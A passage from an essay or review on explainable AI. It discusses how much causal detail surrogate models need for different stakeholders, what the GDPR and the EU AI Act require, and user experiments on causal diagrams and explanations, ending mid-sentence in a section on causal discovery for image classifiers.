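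*Dead Salmons* gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A system has an input of 0 or 1 and two inner nodes, left and right, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals the input. To test a circuit, an analyst sets every node outside it to 0.

If a tester compares only outputs, three circuits match the real system: the left node alone, the right node alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because the left and right nodes are interchangeable. Suppose the tester also sets the left node to 1 while the input is 0. The real system returns 1, but the circuit with only the right node returns 0, so it fails. Setting the right node to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only the left node, which leaves the circuit with both.

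If at least one allowed surrogate answers every question correctly, adding questions can't increase the number of perfect surrogates, so dropping questions can't make the choice clearer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of the problem. Underspecification means that many models fit the available data, and the main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of surrogate. Overdetermination means that the system contains several mechanisms, like the two nodes, that could each produce the behaviour. The main remedy is to ask more searching questions, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the mechanisms. When several explanations survive, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

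A stakeholder doesn't always need to know whether rival surrogates would pass the same test. A surrogate is "causal enough" for her if it gives her good answers, and two rivals can both do so. She needs to know about the rivals if she might later ask something else, or if she wants to know how the system really works. For example, an auditor who wants to rule out a forbidden feature needs to know about them, because a surrogate that omits the feature may pass the same test as one that uses it.

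### Statistical controls

The title *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans found brain activity that appeared to respond to the photographs. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

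The paper argues that methods for explaining networks have similar problems, since many of them produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. It proposes running the same method on randomised copies of a network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

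One of its experiments used BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal state of each layer to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes trained on 100 randomised copies of the network. In another experiment, probes estimated the locations of places from their names. Probes on the final layers of the trained network did clearly better than those on the randomised copies, so some probes do pass this control.

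A surrogate that describes a network's inner steps needs a control of this kind. For a surrogate of a bank's decisions, a simpler comparison may be enough. If the correct answer to 96 out of 100 what-if questions is "refused", a surrogate that always answers "refused" has an error of only 4% and would pass a test with a 5% tolerance, even though it contains no causal information. An analyst should therefore report how well such a trivial surrogate would do.

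The paper also calls for measures of uncertainty, because testers can only try a sample of the possible questions. If a surrogate answers 20 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, an analyst would need 59 correct answers in a row.

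## Which causal questions do different stakeholders ask?

A test of causal detail starts from a list of questions, and people who do different things with a system need answers to different ones. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide the people around a machine-learning system into six roles:

- Creators build or own the system.
- Operators enter its inputs and receive its outputs.
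- Executors make decisions informed by those outputs.
- Decision subjects are the people whom the decisions affect.
- Data subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used for training.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system.

One person can have several roles. If a clinic adopted Bastani and colleagues' diabetes forest, a nurse might operate it and a doctor might act on its output. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is in a medical case, because the doctor is responsible for the advice but the patient usually decides on the treatment. The table gives one plausible question for each role.

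| Role | Person | Typical question | System or world? | How deep must the answer go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Data scientist | Will the forest still work at another clinic? | Both | Very deep: which features it relies on, and whether their links with diabetes hold elsewhere |
| Operator | Nurse | Would correcting this entry change the result? | System | Shallow: the effect of one entry |
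| Executor | Doctor | Would lowering this patient's cholesterol reduce her risk? | World | Narrow but exact: the effect of one treatment |
| Decision subject | Patient | What can I change to avoid diabetes? | World | A few dependences, all of them causal |
| Data subject | Earlier patient | Would the forest change if the clinic deleted my records? | System | Shallow, but about the training |
| Examiner | Regulator | Does the forest treat men and women differently if their records are otherwise the same? | System | One dependence, checked for all kinds of patients |

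The depth of causal explanation a person needs doesn't depend on their technical skill. The patient may have the least training of these stakeholders, but answering her question requires causal knowledge that the forest doesn't contain.

The earlier patient's question is easier, but no surrogate of the trained forest can answer it, because the surrogate copies only what the forest does now. Tomsett and colleagues point out that deleting a record immediately affects a method that looks up stored cases, while a neural network does not change until somebody retrains it. They think data subjects need information about the system and its data rather than explanations of outputs they never see.

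### Easy and hard questions within a role

Creators can answer some of their questions with very little detail. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. To imitate a common mistake, they included the time until the cancer returned, a feature that reveals the answer. They then extracted ten trees of seven nodes each. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was at the top of six. It is much harder to establish whether the diabetes forest would work at another clinic, because the link between nail infections and low risk may depend on who visits a doctor there.

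A small tree can fail to answer an examiner's question that looks equally simple, such as whether a model's predictions depend on gender. The same paper describes ten forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale. Gender appeared in the trees extracted from seven of them, and those forests' predictions for male and female students differed by an average of 0.49 points. Gender did not appear in the trees from the other three, but the average gap in those forests' predictions was still 0.25 points, so an examiner who read only the trees might have missed that they also depended on gender.

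The trees were more useful for finding out who was affected. In five of the seven, the forest used gender mainly for students with low grades in another class. Bastani and colleagues describe the overall gap as the effect of changing the gender label, but their formula compares male students with female students, who may differ in other ways. To isolate the forest's use of gender, an examiner would have to change only the gender label.

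An accurate explanation of a system can still dangerously mislead executors about the world. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, describes an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could let the others recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. A readable set of rules trained on the same data rated patients with asthma as having a very low risk of death, because hospitals had put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, so they did not use it. Even a perfect summary of the network would have misled a doctor deciding whom to send home, because she needs to know what would happen to patients without hospital treatment.

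Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) write in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble distinguishing explanations of a system from explanations of the world. A provider can therefore hardly rely on borrowers to say whether they are asking why the system refused them or why they are not creditworthy.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches the six roles to four types of question, using David Marr's framework from cognitive science. Operators ask what the system does, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. Executors, examiners, data subjects and decision subjects ask why it does this. Creators ask how the system does it and where in the hardware the steps take place.

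His operators include a bank teller who enters loan applications. If a risk score looks too high, knowing which entries most affect it helps her find the error, which is more likely to be a wrongly formatted date of birth than a misspelled surname. She doesn't need to know the steps between the entries and the score, but a software engineer who wants to change the system's behaviour does, because he has to intervene on those steps.

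Answering a why-question, in Zednik's special sense, means showing that the system's calculation corresponds to some regularity in the environment where it learned or where people use it. Most stakeholders should therefore study that environment rather than the system's internal workings. He illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks all had sunny skies and those of enemy tanks had clouds, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A commander who knew only how it classified those photographs would have no reason to doubt it.

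Zednik's account explains why an examiner or executor needs more than a record of inputs and outputs, but it isn't enough for the patient, because the regularity it requires can be just a correlation. "The forest rates you as low risk because people with your diagnoses had less diabetes" answers his why-question, even if the diagnosis is a nail infection. The patient needs an answer that separates regularities that are good enough for prediction from those that would still hold if she changed something.

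### Why a role is not enough

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that sorting people by role conflates what they know with what they want. Doctors and patients can both be executors, yet their medical knowledge differs greatly. An auditor may want the same feature-by-feature detail as a developer without having the developer's training. Needs also change as people get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

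They propose describing stakeholders' knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theories from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A patient who has watched a parent live with diabetes has personal knowledge of the disease, and may need less help understanding its causes than a novice programmer who works for the forest's creator. Zednik accepts in a footnote that people in the same role can differ, but sets these differences aside.

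People in the same role can also have different goals. Sullivan imagines two people, Zoe and Thijs, who use a website that recommends apartments to "users like you". Thijs has six months to find somewhere and doesn't belong to a group that often faces bias. Zoe needs a home quickly and wants to know whether the site filters listings by nationality. Both are decision subjects asking why they see these listings, but Sullivan argues that Zoe must be able to answer more what-if questions than Thijs to count as understanding. The stakes do seem to matter, but perhaps not to the number of questions, since Zoe might need only one reliable answer, about nationality.

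The diabetes tree shows how easily people lose track of whom an explanation is for. Bastani and colleagues designed it for data scientists who want to check a model, but Páez lists it among surrogates that the medical professionals "for whom they are intended" can readily use, and thinks patients could benefit most. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches surrogate methods to developers and to validators such as auditors, and recommends counterfactual explanations for patients and customers, which is nearly the reverse of Páez's advice. The paper illustrates its scheme with an imagined case rather than an experiment, so user studies could help settle the disagreement.

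Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, offer a way to avoid such mismatches. They start from the interest that an explanation should serve, such as safety, fairness or informed consent, and work backwards:

1. What would satisfy this person's interest in this context?
2. What must she understand for that to happen?
3. What information would help her understand it?
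4. Which method can provide that information?

The patient wants to stay healthy. She must understand which of her habits affect her risk, so she needs evidence about the effects of smoking and diet. Methods in step 4 that only copy the forest cannot supply it. Working backwards can therefore show that a surrogate of the system is the wrong tool, which a designer who starts with the tree would probably miss.

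In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge treats explaining a model as only an immediate aim. The ultimate aim, in his view, depends on where people use the model, so he thinks even the stakeholder is the wrong starting point. In medicine, the ultimate aim may be to save lives by getting patients to consent to the most reliable methods, and in law, to establish who is responsible. He cites a conference that asked its audience to choose between two surgeons, where all but one person preferred a human with a 15% risk of death to a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody knew.

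The setting matters, but people in the same setting can have different aims. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a system they understand, while the applicants want to know how to get a better score. If the ultimate aim is for people to accept the system, there is also a risk that providers will choose explanations because they are reassuring.

### What rules demand

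IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines separate transparency levels from 0 to 5 for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At higher levels, users must be able to ask the system why it just did something and what it would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't specify which level a particular system should reach. Its what-if questions concern the system's behaviour, so a high level doesn't guarantee any information about causes in the world.

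When a decision is fully automated, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles decision subjects to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk.

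The Court held that the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

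That is a what-if question about the system. A bank could meet the suggestion by giving the refused borrower the salary figure of 100,000. The Court tied the right to the person's ability to express her view and contest the decision. To contest it, she needs to know how the bank used her data, and the figure is accurate for that purpose. It would mislead her if she used it to plan a change of job, because it ignores her extra savings.

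Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires less causal detail. It covers people who are significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems and who consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention what-if questions.

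The right applies only to systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A diabetes classifier in a clinic would usually fall under the separate rules for medical devices, so under this article the patient might have a right to an explanation from her insurer but not from her doctor.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to Annex III, so Article 86 may have little practical force until then.

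### Means to act or understanding?

These rules leave open what decision subjects are owed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed the standard format for counterfactual explanations, wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change to get a better result. Their format serves the last purpose most directly. It is also easier for companies to accept because it doesn't require them to disclose the system's inner workings.

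Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* that explanations should aim at understanding instead. They worry that when there are many ways to get a better outcome, a provider can mention only the one that suits its own interests. A bank could truthfully tell the refused borrower that depositing 5,000 in her account would get her the loan, which brings the bank business, and leave out that a raise would also work.

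Satisfying one entitlement does not satisfy the other. A borrower may fully understand the bank's approval rule and still aim for too large a raise, and knowing only how large a raise she needs won't tell her whether the rule is fair. The difference matters more in a case from Sullivan's earlier chapter, where a judge denies parole because of crime rates in the prisoner's postcode. The judge owes the prisoner a justification that connects the statistics to him personally and to norms of fairness. Advice to move house would give him a means to act but leave the injustice in place.

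In the diabetes case, reversing the output has no value in itself, since a nail infection could do that without making the patient any healthier. But loan approval is itself the benefit, and a borrower who needs the money may reasonably care more about getting it than about understanding the bank. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's ranking is therefore most convincing when someone wants to challenge a decision, and less so when she accepts the rule and only wants to meet it.

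### Who decides what people need?

When explanations are tailored to their recipients, the system's provider often decides what those recipients need. Tomsett and colleagues say that a system's owners will ultimately decide how far to explain it to each role. They suggest that owners use the six roles to find people with conflicting goals and "plan how best to manage this", for example by limiting what outsiders can see in order to protect intellectual property. Dhar and colleagues warn that explaining a system always involves decisions about whose understanding matters.

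Sullivan describes an extreme case in which an online shop tests which explanation of its recommendations leads customers to buy more. For that purpose, the best explanation is the one that produces the most sales, whether or not it is faithful to the system. The shop could still describe that explanation as tailored to its customers.

One reply is that nobody can avoid selecting what to explain, and the Court of Justice rejected complete formulas because people couldn't use them. This justifies tailoring explanations, but not letting the provider control how they are tailored. The judgment's rule on trade secrets is a better reply to concerns about that control. A controller that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

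Another reply is to find out what people want before designing anything. Suresh and colleagues draw on research traditions that treat everyone's lived experience as expertise, and Langer and colleagues call for systematic studies of stakeholders' interests. Such studies are badly needed, because most of the more than 100 publications Langer and colleagues found connecting explanations to particular interests only asserted the connection. When a paper didn't say who held an interest, Langer and colleagues chose the stakeholder themselves, mostly by common sense.

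People could also ask their own questions. Tomsett and colleagues expect examiners to run repeated what-if scenarios on a system, and a provider could let decision subjects do the same with their own records. The provider would then have less chance to choose the answer that suits it. Lenders would worry about gaming, and they would be right to if their systems rely on features that people can change without becoming more creditworthy. Such a tool would answer questions only about the system, so a patient would still need medical evidence to learn how giving up smoking would affect her health.

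## Does causal detail help people predict and decide?

In experiments, causal explanations have helped people predict what a system will do and choose better actions, but mostly when the explanations included little more than the question at hand required. Extra detail, even when true, often didn't help and sometimes did harm.

The experiments measure four outcomes, which often diverge:

- preference, or which explanation people choose
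- felt understanding, or how well people think they understand
- prediction, or whether people can tell what the system will do
- decision quality, or whether people pick the action that best serves a goal.

Many researchers don't measure whether explanations help people predict or decide. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

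### Showing more of a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either could or couldn't see its weight for each feature.

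In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two weights were the best at guessing what the model, a simple formula, would predict. Those who saw all eight were the worst, behind even the groups that saw no weights. The researchers had not planned to compare eight weights with none, but the result held in a second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

Predicting the model better did not help people make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's price, but those who saw the two-feature formula followed that price no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature black box.

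The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which had no true price. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. People who could see the weights also made worse estimates of the sale price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

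Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In their fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments essentially eliminated the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments.

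The weights show how the software adds up a price, but not what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment, which people needed to know to catch the error.

### Showing more of a causal diagram

People can make worse decisions after seeing a causal diagram, even though it describes the part of the world they want to change. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people to advise a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 89% chose the correct answer, a healthy diet. Only 83% did so after reading a short text about the causes of weight gain, and 80% after seeing the same causes in a diagram.

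About 15% of people who saw the causal information recommended a half-hour walk every weekend, compared with 9% of the others. The diagram marked each arrow with a plus or minus sign but gave no effect sizes, so it couldn't show that one short walk a week matters less than a daily diet. This may partly explain the drop.

A second experiment asked how a man with type 2 diabetes could avoid insulin injections. Seeing a diagram raised accuracy from 70% to 87% among people without the disease, but accuracy fell from 62% to 50% among those with it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with experience struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. But only 23 participants had the disease, and only 10 of them saw the diagram, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the diagram affected the two groups differently was also weak (p = 0.090).

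The researchers repeated both questions with new participants and replicated the results for the weight question and for people without diabetes. A later experiment complicates the explanation, because causal information lowered accuracy on a question about retirement savings from 70% to 58%, whether or not people had experience managing such savings. It made no significant difference on a new diabetes question.

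The questions also differed in ways other than familiarity. The best answer to the first diabetes question combined diet and exercise, so a diagram showing both causes suggested that answer. Nearly everyone could already answer the weight question without a diagram, so adding one could not help much.

People can read causal diagrams when they have no prior beliefs about the topic. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time on questions about invented factories, robots and aliens, compared with 58% to 65% on real-world questions that came with causal information.

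A later series of experiments, reported in *Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023), found a better explanation for why diagrams fail. Participants again chose the best of four suggestions for somebody with a goal, such as losing weight, saving money or raising funds for a cat's surgery. Some saw a large diagram of the whole topic. Others saw only the part relevant to the question, or the whole diagram with that part highlighted. The table gives the percentage of target answers, the ones the researchers had designated as best.

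| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant part only | Relevant part plus two extra factors | Whole diagram, relevant part highlighted | Whole diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, 263 people | 68 | 84 | – | – | 68 |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 59 | 73 | – | – | 60 |
| Body weight, 253 people | 65 | – | – | 76 | 62 |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 66 | – | – | 81 | 65 |
| Twelve topics, 400 people | 54 | 75 | 63 | – | 59 |

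In every experiment, people who saw the whole diagram without highlighting did about as well as people who saw no diagram. Highlighting helped, although in the smaller body-weight experiment the advantage over no diagram could have been chance. The whole diagram contained everything people needed, and highlighting left all of it on the page, so their main difficulty was finding the relevant information rather than combining the diagram with their existing beliefs.

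Adding the two extra factors was the closest these experiments came to testing a small increase in causal depth. The factors were true, and the researchers often chose them because they counted against one of the wrong answers. Adding them still reduced accuracy from 75% to 63%, which was not significantly better than accuracy with no diagram.

Removing detail also made a weaker action look attractive in one question about body weight, where food advertisements affect diet and diet affects weight. Kleinberg and Marsh analysed this question separately because people could reasonably choose either cause. Without a diagram, 96% recommended a change of diet and 1% recommended skipping the advertisements. Among people who saw only the three-step chain, 44% recommended skipping the advertisements. When each step in a chain is uncertain, changing the nearest cause, in this case diet, is more likely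 to work. Cutting a surrogate's causal graph down to one path may similarly change which action seems best, even if every remaining arrow is correct.

These results should also be read with caution because the researchers decided which answer was best and then showed a diagram containing the path to it, so the small diagram was partly a hint. Outside an experiment, whoever prepares the diagram has to know beforehand what the person will ask. A printed surrogate can't adapt to each question, but software could highlight the relevant part of a larger causal graph after the person asks.

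### Comparing causal explanations with other kinds

The diagrams in these experiments described health and money rather than an opaque system. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues built a causal model to explain a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The program is a reinforcement-learning agent, meaning it learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. It does not learn an explicit model of how the game works.

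The explanations come from what Madumal and colleagues call an action influence model. This is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. A variable X has a separate equation for each action A that affects it:

X := F_{X,A}(direct causes of X), when the agent takes action A.

The version for StarCraft II has nine variables, such as the number of supply depots, and four actions. It produces explanations as follows:

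1. The researchers draw the causal graph by hand.
2. They record what happens as the agent plays, and fit each equation by regression to the moments when the agent took the corresponding action.
3. To answer "Why did the agent do A?", the method follows the arrows from A to the results that bring rewards. It reports the beginning and end of this chain and leaves out the middle.
4. To answer "Why not B?", it works out the chain that B would have started and reports where the two chains differ.

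For example, a user might ask why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The answer is that the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings. This answer comes from comparing the agent's one depot with the three that the model calculates would be best before building barracks.

To check the equations, the researchers used them to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were correct about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the model could not represent well.

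They then tested the explanations on 120 people, divided evenly into four groups. One group watched clips of the game without explanations. Another was also told which variable each action was likely to increase. A third received the causal explanations, and the last received a version with a more detailed graph that included the agent's basic actions. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

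| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |

Both causal explanations did better than no explanation and the relevant-variable explanation, but the detailed version's lead over these was not significant. The detailed version was also not significantly worse than the shorter causal version. With 30 people in each group, the plausible range for the difference between the two causal versions runs from about 1 point in favour of more detail to 2.6 points against it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra detail mattered.

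This evidence gives some support to causal surrogates, with two reservations. First, the causal explanations mentioned the agent's goal and the relevant-variable explanations did not, which may explain part of their advantage. Second, the graph describes how actions affect the game, so it can show why building a depot is a sensible move without showing what inside the network led the agent to make it. A later method, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), learns the graph from data instead of relying on experts to draw it, but somebody still has to supply the variables.

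Páez prefers surrogates that state general rules to explanations that give single counterfactuals, and he cites two experiments in support. In one, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Páez reports that counterfactuals alone improved neither ability compared with no explanation, and that rules helped people identify the deciding factor but did not help them predict new advice.

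This result gives a reason to doubt counterfactuals but little reason to trust rules, so it is weaker support than he needs. The rules also failed on predicting what a system would do in a new situation, which is close to the ability he treats as the mark of understanding.

Páez takes the other experiment, by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, to show that rules from decision trees produce better understanding and more trust than counterfactual explanations. But the paper's title, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, credits both kinds of explanation. Madumal and colleagues regard why-not questions as inherently counterfactual, and their own explanations answer them by simulating the action the agent didn't take. The evidence may therefore count against some ways of presenting counterfactuals, especially in isolation, but it hardly counts against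 counterfactual information in general.

Páez's case against other local explanations is better supported. He cites Alqaraawi and colleagues' study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's classification. The maps gave people "very limited help" in predicting how the network would classify new images.

### Confidence and trust

People believe they understand how everyday things work much better than they do, according to Zheng and colleagues. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, following work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. When asked to explain how a zipper works, for instance, people lower their estimates of their own knowledge. Other researchers have found the same illusion about mental disorders.

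A readable surrogate could strengthen this illusion, because a person who can follow every branch of a small decision tree may think she understands the model it approximates. The experiments on causal diagrams show that confidence can be only loosely related to accuracy, though they don't test this effect of surrogates directly.

In the third experiment by Zheng and colleagues, confidence and accuracy rose or fell together. Among people without diabetes, a diagram raised the share who were very confident in their answer to the diabetes question from 42% to 69%, and accuracy rose too. On the weight question, a diagram reduced the share who were very confident from 83% to 70%, which may have been good in itself, but accuracy also fell.

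People's general beliefs about their own knowledge were a worse guide. In the fourth experiment, people who thought they knew more than others their age about managing diabetes scored slightly lower on a test of diabetes knowledge. For personal finance, self-ratings and test scores were unrelated.

Kleinberg and Marsh found something similar when they let 800 people choose how much information to see before each question. People who were more confident about the topics overall were slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.15). People were most confident and least accurate when they chose to see no diagram.

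Asking people to make a prediction before they see an explanation might help. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that thinking through the causal connections in a process reveals gaps in a person's knowledge and reduces overconfidence. Similarly, people spotted a price model's mistakes more easily when they had already made their own estimates. A bank could ask an applicant to predict the effect of a raise before showing her the answer, though none of these experiments tested asking for predictions first with a surrogate.

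Trust seems to depend on things other than prediction. Causal explanations of a StarCraft-playing agent improved people's predictions but had no significant effect on their trust. The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent to trust it, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

Kleinberg and Marsh also mention an earlier experiment in which they and their colleagues left information out of causal models. People trusted a model less when it omitted something they expected to see, and more when it omitted something they did not expect. The second result is worrying for surrogates. If a bank's system uses an applicant's postcode and few applicants would guess that it does, applicants might trust a surrogate that leaves out the postcode more than one that includes it, and they would have no way to notice the omission.

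Martens and colleagues give an opposite example from credit scoring, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model doesn't use it. They warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability while the real reasons for a decision go unexamined. They base this warning on their experience as researchers and practitioners, not on an experiment, but the results on omitted information make it more credible. High trust in a surrogate is therefore not evidence that it is accurate, and a provider who reports only trust or satisfaction has not shown that the surrogate helps anyone.

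### Which results bear on "enough"?

If understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, how well people predict and decide with a surrogate shows whether it has enough causal detail. Prediction matters more to an auditor and decision quality to a patient.

People's ratings of their own understanding can't replace measures of how well they predict or decide. The people who received causal explanations of the StarCraft agent rated them as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations. They also predicted the agent's actions better, but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, so a questionnaire about understanding would have missed the improvement in prediction.

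Preference is also a poor guide, but it isn't irrelevant, since an explanation that nobody opens can't help anyone. When Kleinberg and Marsh let people choose, the results were:

| Choice | Share of choices | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 21% | 65% |
| Relevant part only | 42% | 80% |
| Relevant part plus two extra factors | 23% | 77% |
| Whole diagram | 14% | 70% |

People chose the diagram that worked best more often than any other, but in more than half of cases they chose a different one. Because people chose their own diagrams, some of the differences in accuracy may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, the small diagram did better than the whole one, as it did in the experiments that assigned diagrams at random. The harm from two extra factors was much smaller here and could have been due to chance. Perhaps it was smaller because people who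 asked for a little more detail were better able to use it.

The measures of decision quality are also limited. Participants advised imaginary people by choosing from a short list, and nobody observed whether the advice worked. The prediction tasks covered new apartments and new moments in a game, but did not require people to work out how changing one feature would alter the others. The refused borrower's advice went wrong on this kind of question.

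None of these experiments tested different levels of causal detail across stakeholder groups such as patients, doctors and auditors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited only laypeople. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between participants' experience with StarCraft II and their scores, but the study used a version of the game unlike the standard one. The comparison of people with and without diabetes comes closest, but it depends on the ten people with diabetes who saw a diagram.

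The results on education are a small reason not to assume that more educated people need more detail. In the experiment where people chose their own diagrams, those with graduate education gave the target answer 65% of the time with the small diagram, compared with 78% or 79% for people with less education. But they did no better with the whole diagram, at 54%. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that highly educated people may distrust a small diagram because they suspect that it leaves out something important. Doctors reading a diagram about diabetes might behave differently, however, because they have expertise in the subject as well as education.

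A direct test of Páez's proposal could use the three surrogate trees for the diabetes forest, with 3, 10 and 100 splits. Researchers would randomly assign each patient, doctor and auditor one of the trees, then ask everyone the same what-if questions about the forest, plus the questions each group needs answered in its role. If each group did best with a different tree on the shared questions, that would support matching causal depth to the reader. If the best tree was the same for all groups on the shared questions and differed only on the role-specific ones, the depth should depend on the question instead.

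## How can a causal surrogate be extracted from an opaque system?

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm could supply the trees for such an experiment. But a causal surrogate can take other forms, and Páez does not prescribe one. Researchers have also extracted graphs of features, lists of concept effects, short algorithms and diagrams of a network's inner steps. The choice depends partly on what access people have to the system. An outside auditor may see only its predictions, while an engineer can read and change a network's inner states, and anyone who runs a simulator can rerun it under a different policy.

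### Learning a graph from predictions

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, explain an image classifier using features that people recognise, such as the shape of a bird's wing. A tree that explained the classifier directly would have to split on single pixels, which mean nothing to most readers. Their method needs a set of images, labels for the recognisable features, and the classifier's prediction for each image. It doesn't require access to the classifier itself, so an auditor could use it on a proprietary system.

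1. Record the classifier's prediction for every image.
2. Put the predictions in a table with the labelled features.
3. Run a causal discovery algorithm called FCI on the table. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line when the two are statistically independent, perhaps after holding some others fixed. The researchers tell it only that a prediction can't cause a feature of the image.
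4. Read the marks on the lines that reach the prediction.

An arrow from a feature to the prediction means the feature is a cause of the prediction. A double-headed arrow means something missing from the table influences both, and the feature is not a cause. An arrow with a small circle at its tail means the data are consistent with either of these, or with both a causal effect and a hidden influence. These readings depend on having enough data and on the algorithm's assumptions.

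Sani and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They generated 5,000 images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles, and trained a network to predict a response that depended only on vertical bars and circles. Circles also made rectangles more likely. They then left circles out of the feature table, as an annotator might by mistake. Rectangles still correlated with the network's output, so a method based on correlation would have identified them as important. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and connected rectangles to the output with a double-headed arrow. A user could tell from this arrow that the table lacked a feature that mattered, but could not tell this from a surrogate tree fitted to the same table.

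The researchers also applied the method to two real image collections. One network sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, and they ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes of the network's predictions. LIME and SHAP could only highlight the bird's body, so they couldn't separate a wing's shape from its pattern.

The other network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. The most stable possible causes were infiltration, fluid around the lung and partial collapse of the lung. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia. But they had chosen comparison images whose reports listed no findings, so none of those images showed any of the seven features in the table. A network that responded to any abnormality, whether or not it suggested pneumonia, could have produced a similar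 graph.

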